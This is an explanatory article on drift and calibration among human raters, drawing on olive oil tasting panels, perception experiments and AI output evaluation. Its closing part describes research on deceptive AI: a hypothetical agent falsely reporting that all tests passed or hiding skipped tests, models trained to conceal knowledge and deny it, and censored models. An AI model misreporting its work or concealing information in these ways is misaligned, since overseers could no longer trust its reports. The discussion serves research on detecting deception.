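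Retesting the routine oil several months later would also reveal the change, if the oil itself had not changed. But without an assigned value, the panel leader wouldn't know which score was right.

Panel members can drift together because they taste the same products, discuss them with one another and train new members. A panel that uses its own recent average as a target, as one group did in the beer experiment by Elgaard and colleagues, has no fixed reference for correcting that drift.

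Data on boar taint, an unpleasant smell in meat from some uncastrated male pigs, show how much a panel's consensus can differ from an outside reference. *Feasibility of on/at Line Methods to Determine Boar Taint* (Font-i-Furnols, Martín-Bernal and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which ten assessors detected 61% to 82% of the samples that the panel's average score classed as tainted, but only 8% to 29% of those that exceeded chemical limits for the two main substances responsible. When the researchers raised the limits, the two sets of figures became comparable. The gap therefore depended partly on where they had set the limits, and doesn't show that the panel had drifted.

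### After a failed check

The International Olive Council's *Guide for the selection, training and quality control* (2024) sets different rules for an isolated failure and a repeated one. A taster who fails in one session takes the test again and needs retraining only after a second failure. A taster whose cumulative result, such as a precision number based on six oils, is outside the limits needs retraining straight away because the errors come from several sessions. A taster absent for more than six months must be checked and needs retraining only if they fail the check. Tasters in these situations stay off the panel until their results show they have recovered.

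The second test protects good tasters from bad luck. If a good taster fails one check in 20 by chance, they will fail two in a row only once in 400. But it also helps poor tasters, because someone who fails half of all checks has a 75% chance of passing at least one of two. The leader needs the cumulative results to catch people who repeatedly fail the first test and pass the second.

If the panel's results are outside the limits, the whole panel needs retraining. In the example above, retraining only one taster would return that person to the correct score, which would then look two points too low next to everyone else's.

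In an interview for the European Sensory Network's *Efficient application of panel monitoring can improve the value* (2008), the sensory scientist Ciarán Forde says that training aimed at the specific problem usually corrects poor performance. Forde prefers to call assessors who perform poorly "confused" rather than bad, and recommends talking privately to anyone who keeps struggling, because surgery, medication or lost motivation may be the cause. Monotonous work also gradually lowers morale, and scores worsen with it. This advice comes from a practitioner's experience rather than a trial, but it suggests that a panel leader should find out why an assessor has drifted before prescribing more practice.

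Retraining a rater who has drifted doesn't fix the scores they have already given. The evaluator has to decide whether to correct the scores given since the last check the rater passed or have others rate those items again. Frequent checks limit how many scores are in doubt.

### When problems become rarer

Tasters may drift because their sense of smell changes or they forget the scale. Raters who judge meaning can also drift because the mix of items changes. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed this with colours, faces and research proposals.

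In the face experiment, 48 students judged whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. The researchers had created a scale of 60 faces by blending those that earlier raters scored as most and least threatening. At first, half of the faces shown came from the threatening end of the scale. This proportion stayed the same for one group, but for the other it fell in stages after the 200th face, reaching 6% from the 351st onwards. By the end, the second group was calling faces threatening that it would have called harmless at the beginning, while the first group's judgments had hardly changed.

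The experiment with research proposals was closer to rating AI outputs. The researchers had 361 people rate short study proposals and used the average ratings to class each proposal as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant, tell them it was a natural remedy for itching, and record their reaction when it made them itch. A separate group of 84 students then approved or rejected 240 proposals. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, but they didn't when the share stayed constant.

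Warning people may not be enough to prevent the effect. In the colour experiments, people began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare, even if the researchers had warned them that blue dots would become rarer or asked them to stay consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent participants reduced the effect but did not remove it. The researchers tested these remedies only on dots, so the remedies might work better for ethical judgments. The participants were all students at one university. A later experiment, *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, found the same pattern in judgments of mental illness, but the effects were small.

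This kind of drift could hide an improvement in an AI model. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are clearly harmful and another 20% are borderline. Raters flag all the clearly harmful answers and a quarter of the borderline ones, or 25% of all answers. The company then reduces clearly harmful answers to 4%, while the borderline share stays at 20%. If raters now flag three quarters of the borderline answers, the flagged share falls only to 19%, rather than the 9% it would have reached with an unchanged standard.

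### When people miss rare targets

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. People who search for something rare often start to miss it. This is a concern in medical screening, where cancer may be present in only 0.5% of breast images, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In some experiments, people looked for a letter among other letters. In others, they searched medical images or simulated airport baggage. The paper compared searches in which targets were present 40% to 60% of the time with searches in which they were present 1% to 30% of the time. In earlier research it cites, miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%, or higher, when the only change was that targets became rarer.

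Across the 62 comparisons, people became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with an average shift in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not reliably change. This shift in criterion may be exaggerated, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. Experts were not clearly less affected than novices.

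Feedback seems to explain much of the difference from the experiments by Levari and colleagues, who did not tell participants whether they were right. When people get feedback after every item and targets are rare, they mostly learn that "no" was correct, so they say "no" more readily. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies with this kind of feedback. Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time may widen the category instead, but they don't always. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices looked for cancerous blood cells. Caruso and colleagues report that feedback made both groups more reluctant to identify rare cancer cells, and that neither group's criterion changed significantly without it.

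Raters may drift towards flagging either more or less as a model improves, and an evaluator can't assume which. Raters who classify short answers without feedback might widen their idea of harm and flag more. Those who search long records of an AI agent's work for rare misconduct might miss more of it, especially if a supervisor keeps confirming that there was nothing to find.

Caruso and colleagues describe one possible remedy for misses, in which researchers inserted short blocks with many targets and feedback between long blocks with few targets and no feedback. People remained readier to report a target in the long blocks. An evaluator could start each shift with a few records that contain known misconduct, but raters who report misconduct more readily will probably also raise more false alarms.

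### More flags without better judgment

Suppose a rater judges the same kinds of deceptive and honest texts in January and June. The evaluator knows which texts are which because the writers planted the deception:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive texts flagged | 70% | 85% |
| Honest texts flagged | 30% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Criterion | 0 | −0.52 |

The rater's criterion has moved while sensitivity has hardly changed, so an evaluator who looked only at the deceptive texts would wrongly conclude that the rater had improved. The remedy is to retrain the rater on reference texts near the boundary and explain how much evidence justifies a flag.

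If 5% of a model's real outputs were deceptive, this change would have raised the share of all outputs the rater flagged from 32% in January to 52% in June, even if the model had not changed.

The check needs enough texts to distinguish drift from chance. Changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance if the rater judges 100 deceptive and 100 honest texts each month. With 20 of each, the same changes would amount to flagging only three more deceptive texts and four more honest ones, which could easily happen without any drift.

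Levari and colleagues didn't calculate sensitivity and criterion for their experiments because there was no objectively correct answer to whether a face was threatening or a proposal acceptable. Judgments of harm have the same problem. An evaluator can detect a change in a rater's judgments by comparing ratings of the same items over time, but can't tell whether the rater has become less accurate without first deciding which answers are correct.

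### Drift in ratings of text

Some raters become less accurate within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined data from people who had each labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 people's accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves. Some of these 18 passed the attention checks, which catch people who have stopped paying attention altogether but can miss a gradual loss of accuracy.

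Other changes happen between sessions. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, two people labelled whether passages were annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch.

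Both people also unknowingly labelled 80 passages twice. The one whose rate had jumped changed only two labels to "annoying" and none away from it, which was too few to establish a trend. Hidden repeats can reveal a jump between batches only if enough of them have one reading before the jump and one after. The researchers had put the passages in random order, so the jump should have affected different groups of papers about equally. Comparisons between groups are therefore safer than the overall rate. If a company rates its old model in March and its new one in June, a jump between the two would distort the comparison.

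In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) followed raters of AI outputs for longer. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea. Typically about three weeks later, they rated six more AI ideas and, without being warned, the same human idea. Between rounds, the team adjusted its system for selecting AI ideas to match the first ratings.

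On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, while the unchanged human idea scored 0.44 points higher. After the team subtracted each person's change on the human idea, the AI ideas' scores had fallen by 0.16 points, so there was no sign of an improvement.

The evidence that the whole group drifted is weak, despite the paper's title. The 95% confidence interval for the human idea's change ran from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes no change. The corrected result for the AI ideas is also too uncertain to rule out a real gain of 0.29 points. The study shows more clearly that individuals were inconsistent. Their two ratings of the human idea had a reliability of 0.59, and an individual's score had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the change wasn't noise. The correction was also noisy because it relied on one repeated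 idea per person, and several would have given a better estimate.

Drift also matters in exam marking, because a candidate's grade should not depend on when a marker reads the essay. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) notes that research on educational testing warns of drift in human markers, but the study measured language models that score essays. In all five comparisons between model versions, the severity of the scores changed with the version, by up to 133 points on a scale from 0 to 1,000. A model's severity can therefore change on the day of an update. Evaluators have no such date to look for with human markers, so they have to check for drift repeatedly.

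### Finding out what has changed

A model's average harm score may rise because the model has become more harmful, the raters have drifted, the company has changed its guidelines, or society has become less tolerant of what the model writes. To separate these explanations, an evaluator can use a frozen anchor set, a collection of saved outputs that stays fixed along with their assigned values. Raters score some of these anchors at regular intervals, mixed in with new outputs.

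*Who Drifted* (2026) uses this method to detect changes in an automated judge. If the system under test changes, its new outputs change but the anchors do not. A change in the judge affects the scores of both. The same logic applies to human raters, except that the evaluator needs another comparison to find out why they changed. A group of newly trained people, recruited in the same way as the original raters, can score the anchors using the original guidelines:

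| What changed | Current raters' scores for anchors | New raters' scores for anchors, using original guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The raters | Changed | Unchanged |
| The guidelines | Changed when the new version took effect | Unchanged |
| Social norms | Changed | Changed |

The evaluator must save the outputs, not just the model's name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a provider can replace the model behind an unchanged name without involving the organisation that uses it. Repeating a question under the same model name may therefore produce an answer from a different model.

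Guideline changes are the easiest cause of drift to identify because they have a date. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a content-monitoring system that keeps each version of its policies and periodically relabels older material so that results remain comparable. A company with human raters could also randomly assign them to use either the old or the new guidelines during the same week. The difference between the two groups' scores would show the effect of the new wording.

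Drift caused by changing social norms is harder to detect because the change may take years and affect new raters as well. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* gives the example of bullying. In the 1970s, researchers used the word for intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful one. It now also covers adults at work, online abuse, shunning and some unintentional acts. If new raters give an old anchor a higher harm score than the original raters did, norms may have changed, but the evaluator first has to rule out differences in how the company recruited and trained the two groups.

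Rater drift and a real change in the model can occur together. Suppose the average harm score for new outputs rises from 3.0 to 4.0, while the average for the anchors rises from 3.0 to 3.6. If the raters' drift affects both equally, 0.6 points of the increase come from the raters and 0.4 from the model. This split may be wrong if the drift mainly affects borderline items, as in the experiments by Levari and colleagues. An anchor set with few borderline items would make the drift look too small. The evaluator should include plenty of borderline anchors and calculate the change for clear and borderline items separately.

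### When anchors stop working

Raters can remember anchors, just as they can remember blind replicates. If a rater scores ten of 50 anchors each week in rotation, each anchor comes back every five weeks, or about ten times a year. A rater who recognises an anchor can repeat the expected score while judging new outputs by a different standard. The control chart then stays flat, and the company wrongly concludes that the rater's standard hasn't changed.

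The evaluator can keep some anchors in reserve to detect drift that raters' familiarity with the regular anchors could hide. If raters score familiar anchors correctly but score reserve anchors with the same assigned value one point too high, they have probably learned the familiar items and drifted on everything else. The evaluator should replace learned anchors a few at a time. If the whole set changed at once, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a change in scores came from the raters or from the new items.

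Benchmarks for AI models have a similar problem. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks. One considered a test prompt valid only until someone shared it, because developers would soon train models on it. This developer estimated an expiry date for each dataset and regularly updated the benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

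An anchor's label can also become outdated. A medical claim that was accurate when the evaluator saved it may be false a year later, or a harmless phrase may become an insult. A rater who knows about the change will disagree with the old label and appear to have drifted, and retraining would teach that rater to give the wrong answer.

Some anchor labels can stay valid for years. For example, whether a text contradicts an attached document doesn't depend on later events. Labels for harm can go out of date, so the evaluator should record the date and the version of the guidelines with each one, then ask qualified people to relabel the anchors at intervals without seeing the old labels. If they no longer agree with an old label, the evaluator should keep it for comparison with past ratings but stop using it to retrain raters.

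## Comparing independent panels

A panel can pass all its own checks and still score differently from an equally consistent panel elsewhere. Its members share a leader, reference samples and habits, so having them taste the same oil again won't expose a mistake they all make. Laboratories look for such mistakes through proficiency testing, also known as ring testing.

### How proficiency testing works

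A coordinator divides one batch of oil into identical samples, codes them and sends them to many laboratories. Each panel scores its sample without knowing the other panels' results. The coordinator takes the median of the panels' medians as the assigned value and gives each panel a z-score, based on the method's standard deviation of 0.7. Suppose seven panels score an oil's main defect:

| Panel | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
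|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| z-score | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.7 |

Panel G gets a warning, although an outlying panel, like an outlying taster, may be right. Panel F has an excellent z-score but would give the oil a lower grade than panels A to E would, because its score is above the 3.5 limit for virgin oil.

The usual z-score is also unaffected by which defect a panel names. If all the other panels call an oil rancid, a panel that calls it winey can still get a perfect score, as long as the intensity matches. In *Alignment and Proficiency of Virgin Olive Oil Sensory Panels*, Barbieri, Brkić Bubola and colleagues (2020) therefore calculated a second z-score from each panel's rating of the defect the panels had identified by consensus.

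### A legal grade decided by taste

The panel test for olive oil entered European law in 1991, four years after the International Olive Council proposed it. It helps decide whether an oil is extra virgin, virgin or lampante, which is unfit to eat without refining. Extra virgin oil must be fruity and have a median defect score of zero. A downgrade costs the producer money and can lead to accusations of fraud.

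Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2105* (2022), national authorities approve panels and review their performance every year. When inspectors check an oil, one approved panel is enough to confirm the grade on the label. If that panel doesn't confirm it, the company can ask for assessments by two other panels, each of which tastes the oil in two sessions. Unless both confirm the grade, the oil fails, even if the panels found different defects, and the company pays for the extra assessments.

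This appeal protects well against a single unusual panel. If 80% of panels would confirm an oil's grade, the oil has about a 7% chance of failing, compared with 20% without the appeal. But if only half would confirm it, the chance is still about 38%.

### Six panels and 334 oils

Barbieri and colleagues compared six panels as part of OLEUM, an EU-funded project on olive oil quality. The panels, from Germany, Croatia, France, Italy, Slovenia and Turkey, tasted 334 commercial oils from two harvests. The researchers wanted dependable grades for calibrating chemical tests that pre-sort oils.

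The researchers counted an oil as classified if at least four of the six panels gave it the same grade and more than half also agreed on its main defect or, if it had none, on its fruitiness. They then averaged the panels' medians. They considered the spread satisfactory if the standard deviation was no more than 35% of the average, a limit they chose after looking at the spread in their own results.

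At first, 289 oils met both conditions. For the other 45, either too few panels agreed on the grade, or they agreed on the grade but not on the main defect. The paper's abstract reports 21 disputes over grade and 24 over defects, but the yearly figures in the text add up to 29 and 16.

The panels then tasted the 45 disputed oils again. Each panel received reference samples from the International Olive Council and oils that at least three accredited panels had already assessed. The panel leaders didn't know what kind of dispute each oil had caused, and the tasters didn't discuss the attributes openly. The second tasting settled 41 of the 45 cases.

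Of the four remaining oils, two were on the border between virgin and lampante. The other two had several defects, and too few panels agreed on the main one. The researchers also excluded an oil that smelled of lemon, leaving 329 classified oils, or 98.5%.

### What the second tasting proves

Some of the disputes would probably have disappeared without the reference samples. If six panels each tossed a coin to choose between two grades, at least four would agree 69% of the time. The panels in the study did better, and many of them had to agree on a defect too. But the study had no control group that retasted disputed oils without the reference samples, so it can't show how much the samples helped. The panels also didn't retaste all the oils they had agreed on, and a second tasting of those might have created new disputes.

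The method is also somewhat circular. According to Barbieri and colleagues, the reference materials for the second tasting included oils that the same six panels had already classified with high agreement. If the panels shared a misconception about rancidity, these oils would have reinforced it.

The study also gives more direct evidence that consensus can be unreliable. The researchers sent the panels three oils twice, under different codes. The panels graded each pair consistently, but their consensus on the main defect changed for two of the oils. They judged one oil mainly fusty the first time and mainly rancid the second, and another mainly briny and then mainly winey. The researchers think these oils had several defects of similar strength. For each oil, either at least one of the two answers was wrong or there was no single main defect.

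Agreement after the second tasting therefore shows that the panels can apply a shared standard, but not that the standard is correct. Oils with a known amount of an added defect would provide independent evidence, and OLEUM was developing synthetic rancid and winey reference materials that could help.

### Why two studies reached opposite conclusions

Barbieri and colleagues disagree with an earlier study by Circi and colleagues (2017), in which nine officially recognised panels assessed 16 commercial oils bought in Italy and Miami. No oil received the same grade from every panel that tasted it, and eight received each of the three grades from at least one panel. A Sicilian panel graded all eight oils from Italy as extra virgin, while a Greek panel gave that grade to none of them. Circi and colleagues concluded that the test works for exceptionally good oils but isn't reproducible enough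 to determine the legal grade of ordinary ones.

In reply, Barbieri and colleagues point to their much larger sample of commercial oils. They argue that panels can be reliable if they strictly follow the Council's rules on training and quality control and have better reference materials.

The results differ partly because the studies require different numbers of panels to agree. OLEUM's rule allows two of six panels to dissent. If each panel had an independent 80% chance of grading an oil correctly, at least four of six would be right about 90% of the time, close to the 87% of oils that OLEUM classified at the first attempt. With the same accuracy, all nine panels in a study like Circi's would correctly grade only about 13% of oils.

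The gap between the Sicilian and Greek panels looks like a steady difference in strictness, though, and random errors don't explain it. A majority vote can hide such a difference without correcting it. OLEUM's coordinator sent the panels their z-scores after each batch and gave them shared training samples, so the study is better evidence of what coordinated panels can achieve than of what happens when an inspector picks an approved panel.

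### Borderline oils

Panels disagree mostly about oils close to the boundary between two grades. In a panel of nine, the median defect score is above zero only if at least five tasters notice the defect. If each taster has a 10% chance of noticing it, the panel will downgrade the oil less than once in 1,000 tastings. If the chance is 40%, the panel will downgrade it 27% of the time, and if the chance is 60%, 73% of the time. A modest difference in sensitivity between panels can therefore change the grade of a borderline oil, though it has almost no effect on clean oils.

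In a study by the consultancy Vilcon, a notary prepared 36 coded olive oil samples for 28 recognised laboratories. According to Olive Oil Times' *Study Links €1.1 B in Losses to Tasting-Panel Variability in Spain*, their panels downgraded seven of the 33 officially extra virgin oils. Nearly half of the assessments of oils near the threshold were downgrades, whereas the laboratories almost always agreed about very fruity oils without defects.

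Vilcon estimates that these inconsistencies cost Spanish growers more than €1.1 billion over ten years. The estimate assumes that the original grades were correct and the later panels were wrong. Because 33 of the 36 samples already had the highest grade, the study also had little chance of finding oils that the later panels graded too generously.

eComercio Agrario's *The test panel on the categorization of virgin olive oils* reports that in an earlier study, PricewaterhouseCoopers sent 500 samples to 15 official panels, which disagreed about 27.3% of the oils. When a panel received the same oil twice, it changed its verdict 11% of the time, so some of the disagreement between panels must come from inconsistency within them. The olive oil packers who commissioned the study wanted to show that the method was subjective.

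### Comparing groups of AI raters

High agreement within a group of raters is no better as evidence than high agreement within a tasting panel. Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralis v0.1*, had people in six Asia-Pacific countries judge whether AI answers were safe and culturally appropriate. Three local raters scored each answer, and their agreement varied greatly:

| Rater pool | Krippendorff's alpha |
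|---|---|
| Bangladesh and Singapore | 0.91–1.00 |
| Taiwan, Pakistan and India | 0.35–0.65 |
| Korea, English prompts | above 0.9 |
| Korea, Korean prompts | about 0.5 |

Each country had its own prompts, so these figures don't show that Singapore's raters were better than India's. Of the two Korean pools, one was supplied by a commercial vendor and rated the English prompts, while the other was made up of the study's co-authors, mostly graduate students, and rated the Korean prompts. The lower agreement could come from the language, the prompts or the people. Giving both pools the same bilingual items would help separate these explanations.

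Two organisations' results may not be comparable even when they use the same test. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested three AI agents on the same 12 office and customer-service tasks, but each institute built its own test environment. Depending on the agent and set of tasks, 16.7% to 58.3% of runs were fully correct and safe in Singapore, compared with 15.0% to 35.0% in Korea. The institutes also found different agents to be most often correct on the tasks designed in Korea.

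Language models did the scoring, and people reviewed a 10% sample. Each institute generated its own runs, so differences in scoring can't be separated from differences in the agents' behaviour. To compare the scoring alone, both institutes would have to judge the same saved records.

In a larger exercise, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), Singapore ran tests of fraud and data leaks and sent the results to other government institutes to label. Most of the work was divided by language, but Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's labels for the English records. Annotators disagreed about whether some records showed harm, and some answered "not applicable" more readily than others. The disputed questions included whether unblocking a website is always unsafe and whether an agent may send personal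 data to a doctor without anonymising it. The network recommends agreeing in advance on how to label such cases, which should make labels more consistent but can't establish which convention is right.

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, provide a statistic for comparing two pools that have rated the same items. Cross-kappa measures agreement between raters from different pools, after allowing for chance. The researchers then adjust it for agreement within each pool:

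normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(agreement within pool X × agreement within pool Y)

Suppose two vendors each have an internal agreement of 0.4, and their cross-kappa is 0.38. The normalised figure is 0.95, so the vendors are nearly interchangeable even though their raters are noisy. If each vendor instead had an internal agreement of 0.9 and their cross-kappa was 0.45, the normalised figure would be 0.5. Each vendor would look highly reliable when assessed alone, but the two would be applying different standards.

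A single measure of agreement between panels can miss differences on particular attributes. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) compared raters from two crowdsourcing platforms, Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their average scores for individual clips correlated at 0.94, but Prolific's raters scored videos that froze significantly lower. Differences in values can also reduce agreement about harm. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports a reliability of only 0.24 when people from 30 demographic groups rated the same 1,000 pairs of prompts and images.

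Pools may also agree because their raters use the same AI tools. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports an identical survey of 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, with the same entry requirements. Its checks flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants for using language models. If two vendors' raters consult the same chatbot, their panels could agree almost perfectly without judging independently.

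### A ring test for AI outputs

A company could run a ring test by sending the same 300 saved outputs to four rating vendors. The set could contain 100 texts with a planted false statement, 100 texts that specialists checked for accuracy, 80 ordinary outputs and 20 hidden repeats. The files would remain sealed until scoring began, and coded labels would hide which model wrote each text. Raters would work alone, and vendors would return every individual score.

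Results for the 200 texts with known answers might look like this:

| Vendor | Agreement among its raters (alpha) | False statements found | Accurate texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.85 | 60% | 5% |
| East | 0.83 | 62% | 6% |
| South | 0.84 | 61% | 4% |
| West | 0.82 | 90% | 6% |

West did much better than the other vendors on the planted errors, but it would look like the outlier if the coordinator used the vendors' consensus as the answer key. The ordinary outputs have no answer key, so the coordinator should check West's additional flags on them against sources before treating those flags as mistakes.

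To find out why vendors' scores differ, the coordinator could have each vendor score a random half of the texts under its own guidelines and the other half under common ones. If the differences disappear under the common guidelines, the vendors' own guidelines probably caused them. If the differences remain, the raters or their training are the more likely cause.

Vendors that know they are being tested may assign their best people. A client could avoid this by mixing the test items into ordinary work. Someone without a stake in the result should choose the items, because the choice can favour one vendor. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the international network's three published exercises, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Rotating the lead role would give other institutes some control over the design.

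The coordinator should include borderline outputs and report the results for those outputs separately. Vendors might agree on 98% of clear cases but only 60% of borderline ones. In a set with 90 clear cases and 10 borderline ones, their overall agreement would be about 94%. A company could learn little from that figure about the cases most likely to affect a close release decision.

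## Judging deception

Researchers have to decide what counts as deception before they can plant a known amount of it in a text. A statement can be false, be true but misleading, or contradict the model's own beliefs. These are different attributes, and a rater who sees only the text can't observe all of them.

### What counts as deception

The difference matters when AI agents report on their own work, one of the areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did worse than its predecessor. Suppose someone asks an agent to run 50 tests on a program:

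| Case | What happened | Agent's report | False | Misleading | Contrary to the agent's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Two tests failed, but the agent misread the log | "All 50 tests passed" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lie | Two tests failed, and the agent read the log correctly | "All 50 tests passed" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omission | 40 tests passed, and the agent skipped ten that it expected to fail | "Every test I ran passed" | No | Yes | No |
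| Failed lie | All the tests passed, but the agent thought that two had failed | "All 50 tests passed" | No | No | Yes |

A rater who sees only an AI's report on its tests can't tell whether the tests passed. With the test log, the rater can spot false and misleading reports but still can't tell a mistake from a lie, because the report and the log are the same in both cases.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that someone accept it as true. It counts a model's answer as a belief if the model gives it when nothing pushes it to lie and answers related questions consistently. This definition doesn't require models to believe things the way people do. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, defined as systematically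 trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. The omission in the table would be strategic deception if the agent chose its words to hide the skipped tests.

Counting false statements is a poor way to measure lying. Among 27 models that Ren and colleagues compared, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A panel that only counted errors would have scored the more accurate models higher even if they lied more.

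Raters should answer three separate questions. Does the agent's report contradict the log? Would someone who read only the report be wrong about something they had asked? Does the record show that the agent had information contradicting its report? For the last question, raters look for evidence of what the agent believed and don't have to judge the belief itself.

### Reference samples with known answers

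Researchers usually produce a known lie by asking a model a question under neutral conditions and then giving it a reason to answer differently. Ren and colleagues did this with 1,500 items, 1,000 of them public. Each item has a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, neutral questions about it, and a prompt that pressures the model to misstate it. They counted an answer as a lie only if it contradicted the model's consistent answer to the neutral questions. A language model extracted the answers for comparison, and the resulting verdicts matched those from manual labels in 86.4% of 150 checked cases. That is too many mismatches for an answer key, so people should recheck each item before a panel trains on it.

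In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built the Varied Deception set to test automated lie detectors. It has about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, in pairs. One prompt encouraged the model to answer honestly, and another encouraged it to lie. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. A human panel would need a different setup, because a rater who knows the trivia answer can score well without noticing anything about the text. The panel leader could choose obscure questions or give every rater the same source.

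Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something. One model assumes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates a sentence into French, but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning states both the assumption and the plan to deny it. Control questions cover things the model has no reason to hide, such as the user's age. The translation gives raters some evidence of the deception that they wouldn't have from the denial alone.

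Some models produce falsehoods that researchers did not have to stage. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese models that often make false claims about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge but training has suppressed it. The test set has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts. An automated judge records whether an answer mentions each fact, leaves it out or contradicts it, so the set could also help train people to notice omissions. However, one language model produced the facts and another checked them, so a person should compare them with historical sources before the set is used for training. The subjects are also so narrow that raters might learn to distrust any answer about Chinese politics.

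Ren and colleagues left out lies of omission, so a panel would need to prepare its own misleading true statements. Suppose a source reports that nine out of ten patients recovered within a week, whether or not they took a medicine. One text says this in full. The other says only that nine out of ten patients who took the medicine recovered within a week, which is true but suggests that the medicine worked. The panel leader could randomly give ordinary readers one of the texts and ask whether the medicine helped. If 70% of those who read the short text wrongly said yes, compared with 10% of those who read the full one, the omission misled about 60% of readers. That figure could serve as the assigned value, without anyone voting on how deceptive the text was.

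### When staged lies differ from spontaneous ones

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a reflex, much as an opossum plays dead, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model may also treat the prompt as fiction. In one item from Ren and colleagues' benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its reply as a scene, describing the agent's posture and voice.

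A prompt can also change the belief that the model is supposed to contradict. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop that identity. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, so Gemini was not lying when it called itself Qwen.

Staged items can provide sound assigned values for falsehood, because a false statement is still false if the model was role-playing. Labels for lying are much less certain, because lying also depends on what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive or conceal, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

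Staged lies may also leave different traces in the text than other lies do. Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use a model's internal activity or the probabilities it assigns to words. On instructed lies, the detectors' median balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly, was between 0.81 and 0.85. On the 13 models trained to lie, it was between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing would give 0.50. People who train on instructed lies could also do worse on other kinds of lies.

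A panel leader can check whether raters have only learned to recognise staged lies by keeping one kind of deception out of the training. Raters could practise on instructed lies and then judge answers from censored models. If their sensitivity falls to near zero on those answers, they have learned to recognise the staging.

### How well people detect lies

Psychologists have studied lie detection for decades, almost always with human liars. In a typical experiment, some people tell truths and lies, and strangers judge each statement without training or special aids. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. On average, judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would usually give 50%, and they recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths. These averages correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.2 and a slight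 bias toward judging statements true. In 20 comparisons, experts did no better than lay people.

A low average would matter less if a few people were very good, because a selection test could find them. Bond and DePaulo looked for such people in a second meta-analysis, *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008), which covered 247 samples. After correcting for chance, they found that people's ability to detect lies had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. People differed more in how readily they believed others.

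With differences that small, a selection test would mostly pick lucky guessers. Suppose ability averages 54% with a standard deviation of one point, and a candidate scores 70% on a 50-item test. The test's standard error is about seven points, so only about 2% of the variation in scores comes from ability. The best estimate of the candidate's true ability is therefore 54.3%.

People might be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give few useful ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations in four meta-analyses and found that the main problem was that the signs are weak. The signs people relied on matched the real ones fairly well. This limits what training can do, since it can correct mistaken ideas about what lying looks like but can't make the signs stronger.

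### What lie-detection training changes

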